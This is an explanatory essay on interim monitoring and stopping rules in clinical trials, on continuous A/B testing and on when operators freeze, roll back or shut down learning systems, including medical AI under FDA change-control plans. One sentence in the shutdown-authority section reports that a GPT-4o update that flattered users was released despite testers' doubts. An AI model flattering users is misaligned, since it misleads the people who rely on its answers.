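Someone other than the people running the trial should review the interim results. If investigators learn that a treatment is doing worse, they may enrol different patients or judge outcomes differently, and participants may drop out. ICH points out that nobody can adjust for such changes afterwards. It therefore recommends that an independent data monitoring committee, whose members have no other role in the trial and no conflicts of interest, review the results by treatment group. Even a committee's decision can reveal the results. If a known formula uses the interim result to set the trial's size, anyone who learns the new size can work out the result, so ICH suggests keeping the details of such formulas in a confidential document.

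Ciolino and colleagues stress that the committee makes recommendations to the sponsor and investigators, and that it should consider the boundary alongside everything else it knows about the trial. For instance, an early benefit might come with a worrying side effect or many missing outcomes.

### Do trials that stop early exaggerate?

A stopping boundary limits how often a trial finds a benefit that doesn't exist, but not how much it overstates a real one. Under Pocock's boundary, a trial can stop in A's favour after 100 people per option only if A leads by at least 17 percentage points. The true gap is 10 points, so every trial that stops this way overstates the gap by at least 70%.

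Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured how much real trials that stop early exaggerate a treatment's benefit. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, covering the same 63 questions. Reviewers who could not see the results judged whether the questions were similar enough. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the completed trials found that a treatment cut risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically report a cut of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit.

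The gap was largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. After Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, the gap did not differ significantly between trials with and without a formal stopping rule.

Several statisticians objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), a set of letters to the journal. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor compared the method to sorting patients into "treatment" and "control" groups after seeing who had recovered. Trials stop early because their results are good, so the stopped group is bound to look better. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a subset of its results, and that an average of all the trials, stopped or not, would not be meaningfully biased.

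A calculation with A and B shows how much these objections matter. Suppose there are many identical trials. Each trial's results are checked once, after 100 people per option, and the trial stops if A leads by at least 17 points. Otherwise it continues to 500 people per option.

| Trials | Share of all trials | Average estimated gap (true gap: 10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 16% | 21 points |
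| Completed | 84% | 9.6 points |
| All, weighted by size | 100% | 10 points |

The stopped trials overstate the gap by 11 points, while the completed trials' estimate is lowered by less than half a point because the luckiest trials are missing. The critics are right that this makes completed trials a slightly unfair comparison, and that the average over all trials is correct if larger trials count for more. But a doctor who has only the stopped trial to go on will still be misled.

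In their reply, Bassler's team compared the stopped trials with all the trials, including the stopped ones, and found a ratio of 0.85, so the exaggeration was smaller but still substantial. They also suspected that an early success discourages later trials that might correct it.

In another of the letters, Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming recommended that investigators adjust the estimate, for which statistical methods exist. They thought it hard to justify continuing to randomise people merely to measure a life-saving benefit more precisely. This seems right when the only decision is whether to use the treatment. But if a treatment is expensive or has serious side effects, its use may depend on how large the benefit is. Bassler's team considered early stopping ethically problematic in such cases when there have been few events.

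### Anscombe's rule

Anscombe's model counts the losses of everyone in the patient horizon, so its stopping rule, unlike the boundaries above, depends on how many people the result will affect. The trial continues as long as the expected gain to later patients from more data exceeds the expected loss to the people who provide it.

In the result discussed earlier, A had 60 successes among 100 people and B had 50 among 100. If the designer had no information about the gap beforehand, testing another 100 people on each option would lose about 10 successes, because 100 people would get B, which currently looks 10 points worse. But the new data might show that B is better, and the expected gain from finding this out is about 0.0004 successes for each later person. With a horizon of 1,000, only 600 people would remain after the extra test and they would gain about 0.24 successes in total, so the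 trial should stop. With a horizon of 101,000, later people would gain about 40 successes, so it should continue.

*Bayesian adaptive decision-theoretic designs for multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* describes a stopping rule for trials of several treatments. After each stage, the trial stops if the expected loss from deciding now is no greater than the expected loss from running one more stage and then deciding.

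Anscombe found a shortcut that avoids these calculations. With no prior information, the trial stops when

one-sided p-value ≤ m ÷ N

where m is the number of people on each option so far and N is the horizon. In the example the p-value is about 0.077. The threshold is 0.1 for a horizon of 1,000 and about 0.001 for a horizon of 101,000, so the shortcut gives the same two answers. If A's lead stayed at 10 points, the larger trial would stop at about 360 people per option.

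Chernoff and Petkau worked out the optimal rule for a continuous version of the model. When the trial has used only a small part of the horizon, the optimal threshold is roughly twice Anscombe's, which allows somewhat earlier stopping. Later in the trial, the optimal rule is stricter than Anscombe's. In the cases they tabulated, Anscombe's rule raised the expected loss by at most about 6%.

Both rules loosen the threshold as the trial goes on, as O'Brien–Fleming does, but their threshold reaches 50% when the horizon runs out, so they then choose whichever treatment looks better. They therefore have no type I error rate in the usual sense, because they pick a treatment even if A and B are equally good. That is sensible for two similar treatments that are already in use, but not for approving an expensive drug or one with side effects, unless the designer includes those in the loss. The rules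 also depend on the horizon, so a company that wants to stop early can do so by assuming a small N. It could not do this under a rule that controls the type I error rate.

A designer who does not want to assume which gaps are likely can minimise the worst-case regret instead. *How to sample and when to stop sampling* (Adusumilli, 2022) does this for experiments where each observation has a cost. The best rule again stops at a fixed lead, measured as the average difference multiplied by the number of observations. The size of the lead depends on the cost of sampling, rather than on the permitted false positive rate as in the O'Brien–Fleming test.

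### What the FDA's draft on Bayesian methods accepts

Regulators have begun to consider rules of this kind. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. A Bayesian analysis starts with a "prior", a distribution describing what people know about the treatment's effect before the trial, and updates it with the results. The draft describes three ways to define success.

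The most conventional is to choose the Bayesian threshold so that the type I error rate stays at the usual level, typically 2.5% in one direction. Alternatively, the sponsor can use the updated probability directly. The trial succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial and c is the required probability. With c at 0.98, the remaining chance that the benefit is too small is 2%, provided that the prior was reasonable. The third approach chooses the criterion that minimises expected loss, counting the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of rejecting an effective one. Anscombe's model belongs here.

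A sponsor can drop the type I error limit only if the FDA agrees, and must justify the prior and show how the design performs under other assumptions. Each interim analysis needs a success criterion. The FDA's draft guidance isn't binding, and it mentions expected loss only briefly, without a worked example of a stopping rule.

The draft also suggests using a "sceptical" prior, which treats large effects as unlikely, to prevent hasty stopping. Suppose A leads by 17 points after 100 people per option. Without prior information, the probability that A is better is 99.2%. With a prior centred on no difference and a standard deviation of 5 points, it is only 92%. If A leads by 10 points after 500 people per option, the same prior lowers the probability only from 99.9% to 99.7%. In this example, the prior also overcorrects the estimated gap after 100 people per option, shrinking it from 17 points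 to 6 when the true gap is 10.

*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports an objection from the statistician Frank Harrell. A doctor wants to know the probability that the treatment works given the results, and Harrell argues that forcing a Bayesian rule to meet an error limit confuses that question with a different one. But the limit protects the public against a sponsor whose prior is too optimistic, which is a good reason for a regulator to keep it as the default.

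### Tests for continuous monitoring

Software companies look at their results far more often than trial committees do. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* simulated experiments that stopped at the first significant difference. The false positive rate was above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries kept the rate close to 5%, and with one interim look they raised the maximum sample size by less than 4%. But these boundaries require a final look, which a product that runs indefinitely may not have.

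Always-valid tests solve this problem. If there is no true difference, the chance that an always-valid p-value ever falls below 0.05 is at most 5%, however often the operator looks and whenever they stop. One common version calculates, after m people on each option,

Λ = √(V ÷ (V + mτ²)) × exp[m²τ²d² ÷ (2V(V + mτ²))]

where d is the observed difference, V is the variance of the difference between one person on each option (0.49 for A and B), and τ is the typical size of gap that the designer expects. Λ measures how much better the data fit a range of possible gaps than no gap at all. If there is no gap, Λ has an average of 1 at every look, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The p-value is 1 divided by the highest Λ so far. For yes-or-no outcomes, this formula is an approximation that needs a fair number of people to be accurate.

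The protection requires more data. With τ at 0.1, an observed gap of 10 points becomes significant at about 450 people per option, compared with about 190 for a single test planned in advance. *Experimentation platforms meet reinforcement learning* argues from Amazon's experiments that methods built around error rates are too conservative for continuous monitoring. Many of those experiments had almost no chance of reaching significance and could have ended sooner, and others had strong evidence early on. A rule like Anscombe's makes more sense if the operator is only choosing between two harmless page layouts. An always-valid test is better if the operator will announce the result or someone else will rely on it.

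An always-valid test also limits the false alarm rate for only one comparison. A company that releases a version every five hours makes 144 comparisons in 30 days. At the 5% level, it can expect up to about seven false alarms even if no version differs from the one before. A threshold of 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, would keep the chance of any false alarm in the month below 5%, but it would delay detecting real harm.

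### Freezing, rolling back and shutting down

The acceptable delay depends on how the operator will respond to an alarm. A trial that stops recruiting may never restart, while a software team can often undo a mistaken stop the same day. The operator of an online-learning system can respond in at least three ways, and each needs its own trigger.

Freezing updates keeps the current version in use but stops it from learning. The loss is small if the alarm is false, so weak evidence is enough to justify a freeze. A sudden fall in the share of outcomes the system records should trigger a freeze even if the measured success rate looks good, because the system may be learning from misleading data. Freezing does not help people if the current version is already harmful.

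Rolling back replaces the current version with an older one. If a new version is either 10 points worse than the old one or 2 points better, rolling back has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that the new version is worse exceeds one in six. The operator should therefore sometimes withdraw a version that is probably an improvement, and a rule that waits for a p-value below 0.05 would leave it in use for too long. To estimate that chance, the operator needs a randomly chosen group still using the older version for comparison. Cursor's test suites can catch some faults before release, but they can't replace this comparison.

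Operators need to shut a system down when no available version is safe, or when the harm is irreversible and they don't know the cause. For this decision, a count of serious events may be more useful than an average. Suppose usual care leads to one serious injury per 10,000 people. If the system were equally safe, three or more injuries among its first 5,000 users would happen only about 1.4% of the time, and few operators could justify waiting for a fourth. But the threshold for shutting down also has to depend on what people will do without the system. Shutting down a system that monitors patients overnight could be dangerous unless nurses are ready to take over.

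The operator should also decide in advance who can use each of these powers. An engineer on call should be able to freeze or roll back immediately, without asking anyone whose bonus depends on the release. Restarting is less urgent, so it can wait until someone outside the product team has reviewed the evidence. A monitoring committee that meets every few months would be too slow to handle an emergency, but it could set the triggers, see the results for each version and approve a restart. Reviewers need more than the power to object if the people who want the release can overrule them. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

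Trial committees only recommend whether to stop, and sponsors nearly always make the final decision. For an AI system that can cause deaths, the better default is for an outside reviewer's order to stop to take effect immediately, and for the company to argue for a restart afterwards. A company might reasonably prefer the trial arrangement, since the reviewer does not bear the losses from a false alarm.

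### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, some of these decisions need the FDA's agreement when the system is a medical device. A significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new submission, which would make frequent learning impractical. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

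The plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second is a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set performance criteria and release the update. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If a version fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

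The guidance permits a form of continuous learning, since a plan can include updates the software makes automatically. But the changes must be specific and limited in number, the manufacturer must be able to verify them, and the device must keep its intended use. A program that reads scans could qualify if it retrains on images from new scanners and releases a new version only if it still detects enough cancers in a separate set of test cases. A medical chatbot that makes any change its users approve of could not qualify, because nobody could list the changes in advance.

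These conditions apply to each new version, but they do not limit how many patients may do worse while the device learns. A manufacturer could meet all the performance criteria with a system that explores on patients more than it needs to. Reviewers of such a plan should therefore also ask how much loss is expected during learning and what result would make the manufacturer withdraw the device.
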